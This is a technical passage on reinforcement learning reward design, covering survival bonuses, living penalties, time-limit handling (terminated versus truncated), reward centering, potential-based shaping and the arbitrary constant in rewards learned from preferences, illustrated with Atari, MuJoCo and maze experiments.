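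The experiments on 15 Atari games used a live bonus of 0.01, the best of four values (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1) tried on two of the games. The learned reward did better than the live bonus in 13 games. On a scale normalized by human scores, its lead was 179% in UpNDown, 38% in DemonAttack, and between 1% and 12% in the other eleven. The live bonus led by 11% in SpaceInvaders and 7% in Asterix.

The same results also show how the live bonus compared with no bonus. In Asterix, the agent with the learned reward scored 44% higher than the agent with no bonus but lower than the agent with the live bonus, so the live bonus must have helped a lot. In DemonAttack, the agent with the learned reward scored only 9% higher than the agent with no bonus but 38% higher than the agent with the live bonus, so the live bonus lowered the score. By this reasoning, the live bonus raised scores in 13 of the 15 games,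 although many of the differences are small and each agent had only five runs per game.

Zheng and colleagues expected the live bonus to do fairly well, since most of the games are shooting games and a player who survives longer has more chances to score. The comparison probably still understates how well the live bonus can do, because they reported the best of 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward in each game but used a single value for the live bonus, chosen on two games.

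They also tested the live bonus on simulated robots, where they made learning harder by giving the task's accumulated rewards only every 20 steps. The live bonus still came on every step. It helped in Hopper and Walker2d, but the learned reward did better in four of the five tasks, even when the live bonus was set to the best of the four values for each robot. The exception was HalfCheetah, where the two did about equally well. In Ant, both did worse than no extra reward, and the live bonus did worse than the learned reward.

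Zheng and colleagues add that a live bonus alone, without the task's reward, "would completely fail" on these robots because it does not encourage them to move forward. They did not test this, but their reasoning is hard to dispute. In three of the five tasks, the learned reward did about as well alone as when combined with the task's reward.

### When staying alive is the task

In some tasks, survival is the whole goal. Examples are pole-balancing and keepaway football, in which a team tries to keep the ball from its opponents for as long as possible. In both, a bonus of 1 per step rewards exactly what the designer wants.

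Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, take this idea further by removing the reward from the learning algorithm. Their agent learns which states tend to come shortly before the end of an episode, and rates them as more dangerous the closer they are to it. It then predicts the state each possible action would lead to and chooses the action with the least dangerous result. On the pole-balancing task, the agent learned in fewer steps than several standard algorithms that maximize reward.

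Moazami and Doerschuk also put the video game Pong in this category, because the agent loses a point when the ball gets past its paddle. Pong fits less well, since a player wins by scoring points, and an agent that only avoids danger could keep a rally going forever without scoring.

MotrixLab's *2D Walker Robot* documents one simulated walker with two tasks: standing, where the target speed is 0, and walking, where it is 1. A policy that stands still succeeds only at the first. Jiminy, a simulator for legged robots, by default gives survival a weight of 1 and direction, energy use and failure a weight of 0. A designer who wants the robot to walk has to change those defaults, because a robot that stands still already earns the maximum reward.

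The conflict is sharper when reaching a goal ends the episode. Suppose a robot has to walk to a door and receives 1 per step in an episode of at most 1,000 steps. If it reaches the door at step 300, it gives up 700 in further bonuses. A robot that stands still in a locomotion task only misses the reward for movement, but this robot loses bonuses by succeeding. A designer can also introduce a bonus by accident if a reward learned from data is positive on most steps.

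### Keeping the bonus from rewarding delay

One remedy is to fade the bonus out during training, so that it is large while the robot learns to balance and small when it should be learning to walk. The right timing depends on the robot's skill. With the Humanoid figures, a robot that falls after walking 100 steps at 0.8 metres per second earns more by standing still until the bonus drops below about 0.11. If it can walk for 500 steps, that threshold rises to 1. A fixed schedule may therefore be too fast for one training run and too slow for another, so it makes more sense to lower the bonus as the robot's balance improves.

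Fading out the bonus also changes the task while the agent is learning it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Humanoid bonus of 5 per step can add about 500 to the value of a state from which the robot can stay up. If the designer removes the bonus suddenly, the agent's value estimates will be too high until it learns new ones. Mania and colleagues avoided this by leaving the bonus out from the start, which is the simplest choice when the algorithm can learn to balance without it.

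Tying the bonus to progress deals with standing still more directly. An example walker from the game-engine company Unity used to earn the sum of separate rewards for moving towards a target, facing it and keeping its head high, so it could earn the last two without taking a step. The newer version multiplies the rewards together, which, according to Unity's notes, helps the agent pursue all of them instead of the easiest ones. If the walker's speed reward is close to zero, its total reward is too.

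However, multiplication also removes the early help that the bonus was meant to provide. A robot that has learned to balance but not to move earns almost nothing, barely more than one that falls. A compromise is to give a small bonus for balance and a larger one that requires movement. For example, a robot could earn 0.1 per step for staying upright and another 0.9 if it is also moving at the desired speed. Standing still for 1,000 steps would then earn 100, while walking at that speed for the same time would earn 1,000.

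Bliznashki tried a less direct approach, adding a reward for exploration. Five networks predicted the robot's next pose, and the agent received more reward when their predictions disagreed. His formula also favoured varied poses, such as a leg on each side of the body in mid-stride, over standing with both legs in the same position. He found that the agent needed considerably less experience to learn, but he was one competitor testing many changes. The reward also encourages exploration without changing the incentive to stand once the robot knows how.

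For tasks with a goal, the designer can give a final reward larger than the total bonus the agent forgoes by finishing. In the door example, without discounting, a final reward above 700 makes arriving at step 300 better than never arriving. The robot still has no reason to hurry, because waiting beside the door earns more bonus, as it did in the four-plan maze. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no limit on episode length, a final reward above 99, the loitering threshold derived earlier, removes the incentives both to delay finishing and to avoid it altogether.

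Without discounting, the designer can give the robot the bonus for all 1,000 steps, as in the earlier repair for undiscounted episodes, but only if it reaches the door. The robot then gains nothing by waiting, but it still has an incentive to keep its balance, because if it falls at step 300 it loses the bonus for the remaining 700 steps.

Neither kind of final reward helps much until the robot can reach the goal. Suppose the survival bonus is 1 per step, and an attempt lasts 300 steps and ends either at the door, with a fixed final reward of 1,000, or in a fall. The attempt is better than standing still for 1,000 steps only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. With a final reward of 7,000, it has to succeed more than 10% of the time. Reducing the bonus has the same effect as increasing the final reward, and it keeps the rewards small.

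If the task allows it, the designer can instead let the episode continue after a success, as the Learn to Move organizers did by giving the agent a new target. The robot then keeps earning its survival bonus after it reaches a target, and loses it only if it falls.

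## Time limits and other endings the algorithm must interpret

When an episode stops, the learning algorithm has to assign a value to what would have come next. After a fall or an escape from a maze, that value is zero. But software also stops episodes for reasons outside the task, such as a limit of 1,000 steps. A robot that is still upright at step 1,000 could have kept walking. If the algorithm treats the limit like a fall, it leaves out the survival bonuses or living penalties that would have followed.

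### Two targets for the last step

Many algorithms learn by moving their estimate of a state's value towards a target after each step. The agent hasn't yet received the later rewards, so the algorithm uses its own estimate V of the next state's value in their place, which is known as bootstrapping. At a true ending there are no later rewards to estimate:

Target at a true ending = r

Target at any other step, including a time limit = r + γV(next state)

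Suppose a robot receives a survival bonus of 1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the robot has learned never to fall. Every state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The target for the last step before the time limit is 1 if the algorithm treats the limit as a true ending, and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if it bootstraps. For a less skilled robot that would fall 50 steps after the limit, the bootstrapped target is about 40. With a living penalty of 1 per step instead, the target is −1 if the limit is treated as a true ending and as low as −100 with bootstrapping, so treating the limit as an ending makes reaching it look like a way to avoid further penalties.

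An agent that can't see how much time is left may receive both targets for the same state. A balanced pole, for example, looks the same at step 10 as at step 1,000. If the pole never falls and the algorithm treats a limit of T steps as an ending, one step in every T has a target of 1 and the others have a target of 1 + 0.99V. The estimate V then settles at about 91 for a limit of 1,000 steps, 67 for 200 steps and 34 for 50 steps. With the 50-step limit, the mistake has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.97.

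### Limits inside and outside the task

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) recommends handling a time limit according to why it exists. If the task itself lasts a fixed time, the cut-off is a true ending and the agent's input should include the time remaining. If the limit is only there to restart the agent often and give it varied experience, the algorithm should bootstrap at the cut-off.

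One comparison of ways to handle time limits uses a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carries a penalty of 1, staying put carries no penalty, and the episode ends at a goal or after 3 steps. The agent starts in a random square, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

- The standard agent treats the limit as an ending but can't see the time. It always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time.
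- The time-aware agent goes to the nearest goal if it has enough time and otherwise stays put, which is the best policy for a 3-step task.
- The bootstrapping agent always heads for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy if the limit is only a feature of training.

The standard agent's policy is wrong for both tasks. Under Pardo and colleagues' formula, the agent leaves out the next square's value in one update out of three, except beside a goal. A square two moves from the larger reward therefore gets a value of about 31, instead of the 47.5 it gets with bootstrapping. A square four moves away gets about 12, although the agent can't reach the goal from there in 3 steps.

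The agent can avoid the penalty in this grid by staying put, so the penalty isn't constant per step. With a constant penalty, a time-aware agent too far from both goals to reach either in time would lose the same amount whether it moved or not.

A survival bonus can also produce different behaviour under the two correct treatments. Suppose an agent is one step from a goal that pays 10 and ends the episode, the bonus is 0.2 per step, and γ is 0.99. The bonus exceeds the threshold of 0.10 derived earlier, so delaying the finish raises the return. If a 50-step limit belongs to the task, a time-aware agent should wait for 49 steps and reach the goal on the 50th. If the limit is only for training and the algorithm bootstraps, the agent should never reach the goal.

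### Experiments with walking robots and mazes

Pardo and colleagues also tested both treatments with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. In Hopper, the one-legged robot, a time-aware agent with a limit of 300 steps learned to dive forward just before the end to gain a little distance. With no discounting (γ = 1), the standard agent learned to stay in place and collect its survival bonus. Its targets conflict most in this setting because the same pose is worth about 1 on the last step before the limit but can be worth hundreds early in the episode.

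Diving at the end is sensible in a 300-step task but useless for a robot that should keep going. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper agents on episodes of at most 200 steps, then evaluated them for up to a million steps. Across 40 training runs, the standard agent's longest evaluation lasted 7,238 steps, while the bootstrapping agent reached the million-step limit 7 times. In another task, where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, the best evaluation reached 36 targets with bootstrapping and 21 without. These are best results, so they show what bootstrapping makes possible more than what a typical run achieves.

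Another of their experiments used a living penalty of 1 per step in a maze with a 200-step limit. If the limit counts as an ending, the square where time runs out gets a target of −1, the same as a square beside the goal. The algorithm learned from a store of past experience. As the agent improved, the places where it ran out of time changed, so the stored endings became misleading. A larger store made learning much worse, but its size made almost no difference when the algorithm bootstrapped at the time limit.

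The same mistake can affect how researchers judge a finished policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes robot attempts stopped for taking too long. Assuming that these attempts would never have succeeded makes the policy look worse than it is.

### Terminated and truncated

Gym, the predecessor of the Gymnasium library, used to send one main signal, "done", at the end of every episode. It recorded time limits separately, but many programmers overlooked this and switched off bootstrapping whenever "done" appeared. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly. (DQN is another common learning algorithm.)

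Gym 0.26 replaced "done" with two signals. "Terminated" means that the task itself ended, and "truncated" means that something outside the task stopped the episode. The algorithm should bootstrap unless "terminated" is true. The developers rejected changes that would have let old programs keep running, because users would never have noticed that those programs treated both endings the same way.

A time limit counts as termination if it is part of the task. Boundaries can be harder to classify. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, but the library's pole-balancing task terminates the episode when the cart reaches the edge of the track. If that counted as truncation, the algorithm would add an estimated value for the position beyond the edge. The agent never gets experience there to correct the estimate, and it might have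 little reason to keep the cart on the track.

Even with the right signal, a program can bootstrap from the wrong state. *rl-triton* (2026) points out that the next state in the program's records after a cut-off belongs to a new episode. The program therefore has to supply the value of the state where the old episode stopped.

### Making every episode the same length

Designers can avoid some of these problems by removing early endings, since a per-step constant can't change the ranking of policies when all episodes are equally long. The algorithm still has to handle the final cut-off correctly. The Control Suite supplies a discount factor with each step, and *dm_control* specifies that for nearly all tasks this factor is 1 even on the last step, which signals that the algorithm should bootstrap.

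The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, recommends fixed-length episodes for testing learned rewards, partly because an early ending reveals information about the task. By default, the library raises an error when a user trains certain algorithms on episodes of varying length. The documentation acknowledges that the main drawback of fixed-length episodes is slower training, because they include steps on which the agent's actions no longer matter. If a pole falls at step 20 of a 500-step episode, the agent learns very little about balancing from the remaining 480 steps.

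The designer may also have to change the reward. A bonus of 1 on every step no longer encourages the agent to balance the pole, since the agent receives 500 whether or not the pole falls, so the bonus has to depend on the pole being upright. A maze penalty has to stop when the agent reaches the goal, or a fast route will score no better than a slow one. In both cases, the reward is no longer a per-step constant because the designer has to build into it what the early ending used to imply.

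### Crashes from which the agent recovers

Some failures interrupt a task without ending it. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) train small cars to drive fast around a track. After a crash, a separate controller moves the car away from the wall and driving resumes. Treating the crash as an ending removes all the reward the car would earn afterwards, which adds a "hidden collision penalty" to the one the designers chose. The faster the car recovers, the larger this error becomes.

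Treating the crash as a time limit is the opposite mistake, because it assumes that recovery takes no time. Honda and colleagues instead discount the value after recovery by the number of steps the recovery took. Suppose driving earns 1 per step, recovery earns nothing, the state after recovery is worth 100, and γ is 0.99. If recovery takes 38 steps, the average in one of their simulations, the crash step is worth about 69 before any explicit penalty. The table compares this with the other two treatments and gives results from one simulated track. Each test ended at the first crash or after 500 steps.

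| Treatment of a crash | Value of the crash step in the example | Average test return | Tests ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ending | 1 | 52.9 | 70% |
| Time limit | 100 | 11.1 | 100% |
| Actual recovery time | 69 | 139.7 | 3% |

The last method also subtracted an estimate of the average reward from each reward, which makes learning more stable. Without this subtraction, its return was only 47.4, so the better target wasn't enough by itself. On a real track, where driving continued after crashes, the full method scored 68.3 and the version that treated crashes as endings scored 3.9. Each of these scores comes from a single training run.

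### Observers who can stop the agent

A person watching a robot may also end an episode by pressing an emergency stop. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) tested how much the coding of such a stop matters in a simulated Moon landing. They took a policy that already had some skill and continued training it with no penalty for a stop, which should have left it unchanged. When they coded stops as terminations, the policy learned to avoid being stopped and its success rate collapsed. They therefore treat a stop as a truncation with a penalty of 1, so the target is −1 + γV(next state). This lets the designer choose how much a stop counts, rather than leaving that to the value of the rest of the episode.

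In other settings, the agent really does lose the rest of the episode. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model these with what they call a Termination Markov Decision Process, or Termination MDP. An observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, assigns a hidden cost to each action in each state. The costs add up over the episode, and good behaviour can have a negative cost that makes up for earlier mistakes. If the total so far is C, the probability that the observer ends the episode at that step is

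1/(1 + e^(b − C))

where b sets the observer's initial patience. After a stop, the agent receives zero reward for the rest of the episode.

With b = 5, the observer has a 0.7% chance per step of stopping the agent at a total cost of 0, 12% at a cost of 3, and 50% at a cost of 5. If the agent adds no further cost and the episode has no other limit, it can expect about 149, 8 and 2 more steps respectively. With a survival bonus of 1 per step, the expected total bonus from those steps is the same as their number, so the agent has a strong reason to keep its cost low.

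Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and collecting reward are aligned goals, because an agent that survives longer can collect more. This depends on their assumption that every reward lies between 0 and 1. If the designer subtracted 1 from each reward, no step's reward would exceed the zero that follows termination. An agent whose original rewards were all 0 would then expect to lose 149 with a patient observer and only 2 with one whose total had reached 5, so it would do better to annoy the observer deliberately.

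The agent in their model has to estimate the costs, using both the steps when the observer stopped it and all the steps when the observer didn't. Their practical algorithm, TermPG, adds the estimated total cost to the agent's description of the state. It also uses the estimated probability of not being stopped at each step as a discount factor, so rewards that the agent may be stopped before reaching count for less. The table shows average rewards over five training runs in a driving game and four simplified Atari games.

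| Task | Standard algorithm | Standard algorithm with a fixed penalty for being stopped | TermPG | TermPG without the survival discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, observer dislikes coins | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Driving, observer modelled on people | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Space Invaders | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
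| Asterix | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A fixed penalty makes being stopped worse for the agent but doesn't identify which earlier actions led the observer to stop the episode. That may explain TermPG's large lead in Breakout, where the observer disliked the paddle staying in certain places. The evidence about human observers is weaker. Five people marked where they would have stopped a drive, and a model trained on 512 of these stops then acted as the observer. In that test, TermPG's lead over the fixed penalty was smaller than the variation between training runs.

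## Effects on learning speed, and removing the constant safely

A per-step constant can slow down or speed up learning even when it doesn't change the best policy. Learning algorithms usually start with value estimates near zero. If rewards average 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the true values are around 50, and adding 100 to every reward raises them to around 10,050. The algorithm has to learn these large values for every state, although only the differences between actions affect what the agent should do. If one action is worth 2 more than another, an error of 0.1% in each estimate, or about 10, is enough to hide the difference.

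### Starting values and exploration

The constant also affects which actions the agent tries. Suppose an agent has two untried actions, both with an estimated value of 0, and neither brings any reward at first besides the constant c. The algorithm moves an estimate halfway towards its target after each try. If c is −1, the estimate for the first action falls to −0.5, so the agent tries the other one next. If c is 1, the estimate rises to 0.5, and the agent repeats the first action without finding out what the other does.

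As Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, shifting the rewards is equivalent to changing the starting values. This is easiest to see in Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Let k = c/(1 − γ), and write each estimate under the shifted rewards as Q + k. The target for an ordinary step is then

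r + c + γ(max Q(s′, a′) + k) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) + k

because c + γk = k. Subtracting k from the estimate and the target leaves the usual update with the original rewards. Only the starting point differs, since an estimate of 0 under the shifted rewards corresponds to Q = −k. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward is therefore like starting every estimate 10 higher. Each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to actions it has tried less. Adding 1 is like starting every estimate 10 lower, which makes untried actions look bad.

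This equivalence fails when an episode ends. The target for the last step is r + c, which in terms of the original rewards treats the terminal state as worth −k. With c = −1 and γ = 0.9, that value is 10, the same as the other initial estimates. Those estimates fall as the agent gains experience, but the terminal state's value stays at 10. A living penalty therefore encourages exploration only temporarily, while the incentive to end the episode remains.

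In a maze where only the goal gives a reward, Sun and colleagues found that subtracting a constant from the reward made Q-learning much faster. It also did better than a method that rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. Simple random exploration worked about as well in mazes of size 2, 5 and 10, but at sizes 15 and 20 the agent needed the extra exploration that the subtraction caused.

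The same reasoning explains why an exploration bonus can backfire. Random network distillation trains one neural network to imitate another and rewards the agent where the imitation is poor, usually because the state is unfamiliar. At the start of training every state is unfamiliar, so the agent receives a bonus of about 1 on every step. This makes untried actions look worse than they are. Sun and colleagues added the bonus to DQN in five exploration tasks, and DQN always did worse with the bonus than without it. When they subtracted 1 or 1.5 from the bonus so that it was never positive, DQN did better than it had with no bonus.

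A positive constant can help an agent that learns only from recorded data by making actions missing from the data look worse. This is safer because the agent can't try those actions to check whether its estimates of them are too high. In Sun and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, adding 8 to every reward usually improved learning from such data, while subtracting a constant made it worse. The best constant depended on the dataset, with 1 working better than 8 on one Hopper dataset and 50 working better than 8 on one Walker dataset.

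In tests of the exploration bonus with shifts from −0.05 to −10, values between −1 and −2.5 worked best. The most extreme shifts made the agent explore for too much of its limited training. Sun and colleagues have no theory for choosing the constant.

Their argument that the best policy stays the same also assumes that rewards never stop, but they use the method in tasks that end. This does no harm in a maze with one goal and no other rewards, because the agent should take the shortest route with or without the penalty. The Humanoid result is harder to interpret. Subtracting 5 from every reward improved final performance by about 60%, but 5 is also Humanoid's default survival bonus. The shift may have helped partly by cancelling this bonus, which Mania and colleagues removed because it rewards standing still. HalfCheetah is a cleaner test because falling doesn't end the episode. In a version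 that rewarded only fast movement, subtracting 0.5 sped up learning and adding 0.5 slowed it down.

### Reward centering

Naik and colleagues remove the constant with reward centering, which estimates the average reward and subtracts it from every reward. In their three-state loop with γ = 0.99, centering changes the state values from 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. This subtracts 100 from each value and leaves the differences between states unchanged.

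The simplest estimate is a running average of the rewards so far. However, an agent may follow one policy while learning the values of another, and the running average then measures the wrong policy. In one test, the policy of interest earned 0.25 per step, but the agent was following a policy that earned about 0.5. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend updating the average R̄ with the same error that updates the values:

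δ = R − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

Here α sets how fast the values change, and η sets how fast the average changes relative to them. If the error is usually positive, both the values and the estimated average rise.

They tested this on a task in which an agent manages a queue for a set of servers. Accepting a job gives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on its priority, and rejecting it gives 0. With γ = 0.99, standard Q-learning produced values of around 268 for the states it visited late in training, while Q-learning with centering produced 0.42. With γ = 0.999, the figures were 1,434 and 0.51.

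Naik and colleagues then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward and subtracted the same number from the results to make them comparable. Standard Q-learning behaved very differently across the five versions, although the best policy was the same in all five. With centering, the learning curves were nearly identical. They found the same pattern when an agent had to move a puck, balance a pendulum or catch falling fruit. In the fruit task, standard Q-learning worked well with the original rewards, but its performance varied a lot with the shifted ones.

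Wan and colleagues tested a much larger shift on simulated robots in continuing tasks. When they added 100 to every reward, the four algorithms lost between 55% and 96% of their advantage over random behaviour in HalfCheetah, and three of the four did worse than random in Humanoid. Subtracting 100 had similar effects, so the optimism from a negative shift doesn't help when the shift is this large. Centering eliminated the harm from the shift.

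Centering also helped with the original rewards. For the algorithm SAC, the mean improvement over 15 robot tasks was 158%, but almost all of this came from one swimming task, where the improvement was 2,273%. The mean for the other 14 was about 7%. Wan and colleagues also found that discount factors close to 1 still hurt performance in these larger tasks, though less than they did without centering.

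All these results come from continuing tasks, and Naik and colleagues explain why they did not apply centering to episodes. In a grid with a reward of −1 on every step until the goal, the average reward is −1. Centering subtracts this average, which makes every reward 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal.

### Potential-based shaping

The theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* offers a way round this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

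F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If terminal states have a potential of zero, this never changes which policies are optimal. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the additions are worth

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). With Φ(s_T) = 0, this leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions.

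Rewarding progress can go wrong when the reward doesn't come from a potential. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step towards a goal and nothing for steps away from it. The agent can then collect rewards forever by stepping back and forth. If the reward came from a potential, each step back would take away roughly what the step forward had added. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* traces several well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that don't come from a potential.

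Conversely, an added reward that doesn't have this form can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. A living penalty is safe in a maze with a single goal because of such an assumption. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

### Centering rewards when episodes end

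Naik and colleagues note that centering is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, use this observation to extend the method to episodes. They set Φ(s) = b/(1 − γ) for every ordinary state, where b is the amount to subtract, and Φ = 0 for terminal states. On an ordinary step, the shaping adds

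γb/(1 − γ) − b/(1 − γ) = −b

On the step that ends the episode, it adds

0 − b/(1 − γ) = −b/(1 − γ)

The first T − 1 steps of an episode therefore receive −b each, and the last step receives −b/(1 − γ). Their discounted total is

−b(1 − γᵀ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) − γᵀ⁻¹b/(1 − γ) = −b/(1 − γ)

The terms that contain T cancel, so every episode loses the same amount however long it lasts. For example, with b = 1 and γ = 0.9:

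| Episode length | Shift from earlier steps | Shift from the last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | −1.90 | −8.10 | −10 |
| 10 | −6.13 | −3.87 | −10 |

The larger amount on the last step makes up for the missing payments after the end.

With this correction, centering preserves the task in Naik and colleagues' grid. If b is −1 and γ is 0.9, ordinary steps give −1 + 1 = 0, and the step into the goal gives −1 + 10 = 9. A 3-step route then has a return of 7.29 and a 10-step route 3.49, compared with −2.71 and −6.51 before centering. Both returns are 10 higher, so the shorter route is still better by the same amount.

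The correction also makes the terminal state worth 0 again in terms of the original rewards, so using a fixed b is once more equivalent to changing only the initial value estimates. The correction applies only when an episode truly ends, so a step cut off by an outside time limit is treated as an ordinary step.

In practice the algorithm has to learn b, so the potential changes during training, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed potential. De Asis and colleagues deal with this by treating b as a single number that the algorithm adds to all its value estimates and learns along with them. They prove that b and the other estimates converge when the algorithm evaluates a fixed policy and calculates each value as a weighted sum of state features. The proof doesn't cover neural networks or a policy that changes during learning.

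They also describe b as roughly the value of a typical state, spread over the remaining steps. They point out that it is not an average reward in the usual sense, because any policy that finishes has a long-run average of zero once the zero rewards after the end are counted. An inaccurate b may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

### Episodes without discounting

When γ = 1, the potential b/(1 − γ) is undefined, and no fixed reward at the end of the episode can cancel a per-step constant. If b is subtracted at each step, the final reward would have to include an extra 3b after 3 steps and 10b after 10. This offset depends on the number of steps taken, so the agent can predict it reliably only if its state includes a step count.

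De Asis and colleagues avoid this by using a potential of b instead of b/(1 − γ). The shaping then adds −(1 − γ)b on ordinary steps and −b on the last step. When γ = 1, only the last step's reward changes. Every episode that ends loses b in total.

In a maze with a living penalty of 1, suppose b is −10. Every ordinary step still gives −1, but the last step gives −1 + 10 = 9. A 3-step route then has a return of 7 instead of −3, and a 10-step route 0 instead of −10. This brings the values closer to zero on average, as centering is meant to, but keeps the penalty on each step.

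This version is safe only if the agent can't do better by never finishing the episode. Suppose the goal gives 1, all other rewards are 0, and b is 2. Reaching the goal then has a return of −1, so wandering forever, with a return of 0, is better. A living penalty prevents this. De Asis and colleagues' convergence proof for γ = 1 assumes that episodes keep ending.

### Where centering helped and where it did not

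De Asis and colleagues first tested centering on a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent starts in one corner and the episode ends in the opposite corner. The version they call "painful" gives a reward of −1 on every step, while the sparse version gives 1 at the end and 0 before that. They used γ = 0.9 and averaged 100 runs. Centering greatly increased the rate at which Q-learning completed episodes in the painful grid but made little difference in the sparse one.

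They suggest that centering helps more when values differ more between states. In the painful grid, the best values range from −8.5 at the start to −1 beside the goal. In the sparse grid, they range from about 0.17 to 1. But this can't be the whole explanation, because for every policy

painful value = 9 × sparse value − 10

Multiplying all rewards by 9 does not affect Q-learning with a table of values that start at zero, because every estimate becomes 9 times larger. The difference between the two grids must therefore come from the constant −10, which puts the true values in the painful grid well below the starting estimates. This also helps explain why both algorithms learned more slowly in the sparse grid, where the agent explores less because zero is a pessimistic starting value rather than an optimistic one.

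The larger experiments used neural networks that learn from each step as it happens, without storing past experience. De Asis and colleagues compared each algorithm with and without centering, averaging results over 30 runs per task.

| Group of tasks | Centering helped | Little or no difference |
|---|---|---|
| MinAtar, simplified Atari games | Asterix, Freeway, Seaquest, Space Invaders | Breakout |
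| MuJoCo, simulated robots | Ant, HalfCheetah | Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d |
| Reacher, modified to give −1 per step | Easy and hard versions | None |

Ant and HalfCheetah had the largest returns of the five robots, which fits the idea that centering helps when values are far from zero. To test the finding from the painful grid, De Asis and colleagues modified Reacher, where a simulated arm reaches for a target. In the hard version, they made the target smaller so that episodes would last longer and values would be further from zero. Centering helped significantly in both versions. PopArt, an older method that rescales and centers values, gave less consistent results in the games and no significant improvement on the five MuJoCo robots.

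Centering never did worse than the original algorithm in these tests, partly because De Asis and colleagues tried six values of η in each of the larger experiments and reported the best. A very small η leaves b almost unchanged, so a wide enough search should find a setting close to the original algorithm. They acknowledge that having to tune η is a drawback, and suggest that an algorithm might learn to set it automatically.

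The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the correction at the end of an episode, because none of them centers the rewards without it. HalfCheetah, one of the two robots that improved, has no early endings for the correction to act on. The main support for the correction is therefore the proof that it preserves the ranking of policies. The experiments show that an algorithm can use it and still learn faster in many episodic tasks.

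## Learned rewards whose constant nobody chose

Many designers train a model to produce the reward, using people's judgements of the agent's behaviour or an expert's demonstrations, instead of writing the reward by hand. The average level of a learned reward is often just a side effect of the training method, but it acts like a per-step constant when the agent can influence the length of an episode. The agent then gets an unintended push to prolong episodes if the level is too high, called survival bias, or to end them if it is too low, called termination bias.

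### What comparisons leave open

People usually find it easier to say which of two short clips they prefer than to give each clip a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way of turning such choices into a reward, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a score r, and the probability that a person prefers item 1 to item 2 is

P = e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

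Only the difference between the scores matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this model to one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards on its steps.

Suppose two clips of 25 steps have scores of 3 and 2, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. Adding a constant c = 1 to every step's reward raises the scores to 28 and 27, and the prediction is still 73%. Every value of c fits comparisons between clips of the same length equally well, however many the designer collects. But c matters when the reward is used to train an agent in episodes of varying length. With γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 10, any c above about 0.10 makes waiting forever better than finishing.

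Comparisons between clips of different lengths could determine the constant. If one clip has 35 steps and the other 25, adding 0.1 to every reward raises the longer clip's score by 1 relative to the shorter one's, which is enough to move the predicted chance that a person prefers it from 50% to 73%. This works only if people judge a clip by its total reward. Someone who ignores length and judges the average quality of the behaviour would give the model a misleading constant. The constant doesn't matter when a model scores a whole answer once, because it then adds the same amount to every episode, but it does matter with process rewards, which score each step of the answer.

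Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero, noting that the position of the rewards is "underdetermined by our learning problem". *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) uses the same method with 25-step clips. Every 100,000 steps, it normalizes the rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the stored clips.

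Setting the mean to zero picks a constant without any evidence that it is the right one. In a task with early endings, it makes the time after the end worth as much as average behaviour in the clips. An agent then gains by ending the episode if it does worse than this average, and by prolonging it if it does better. The end-of-episode correction that De Asis and colleagues use for centering wouldn't help either, because it preserves the learned reward's ranking of policies, including any part of that ranking that comes from an arbitrary c.

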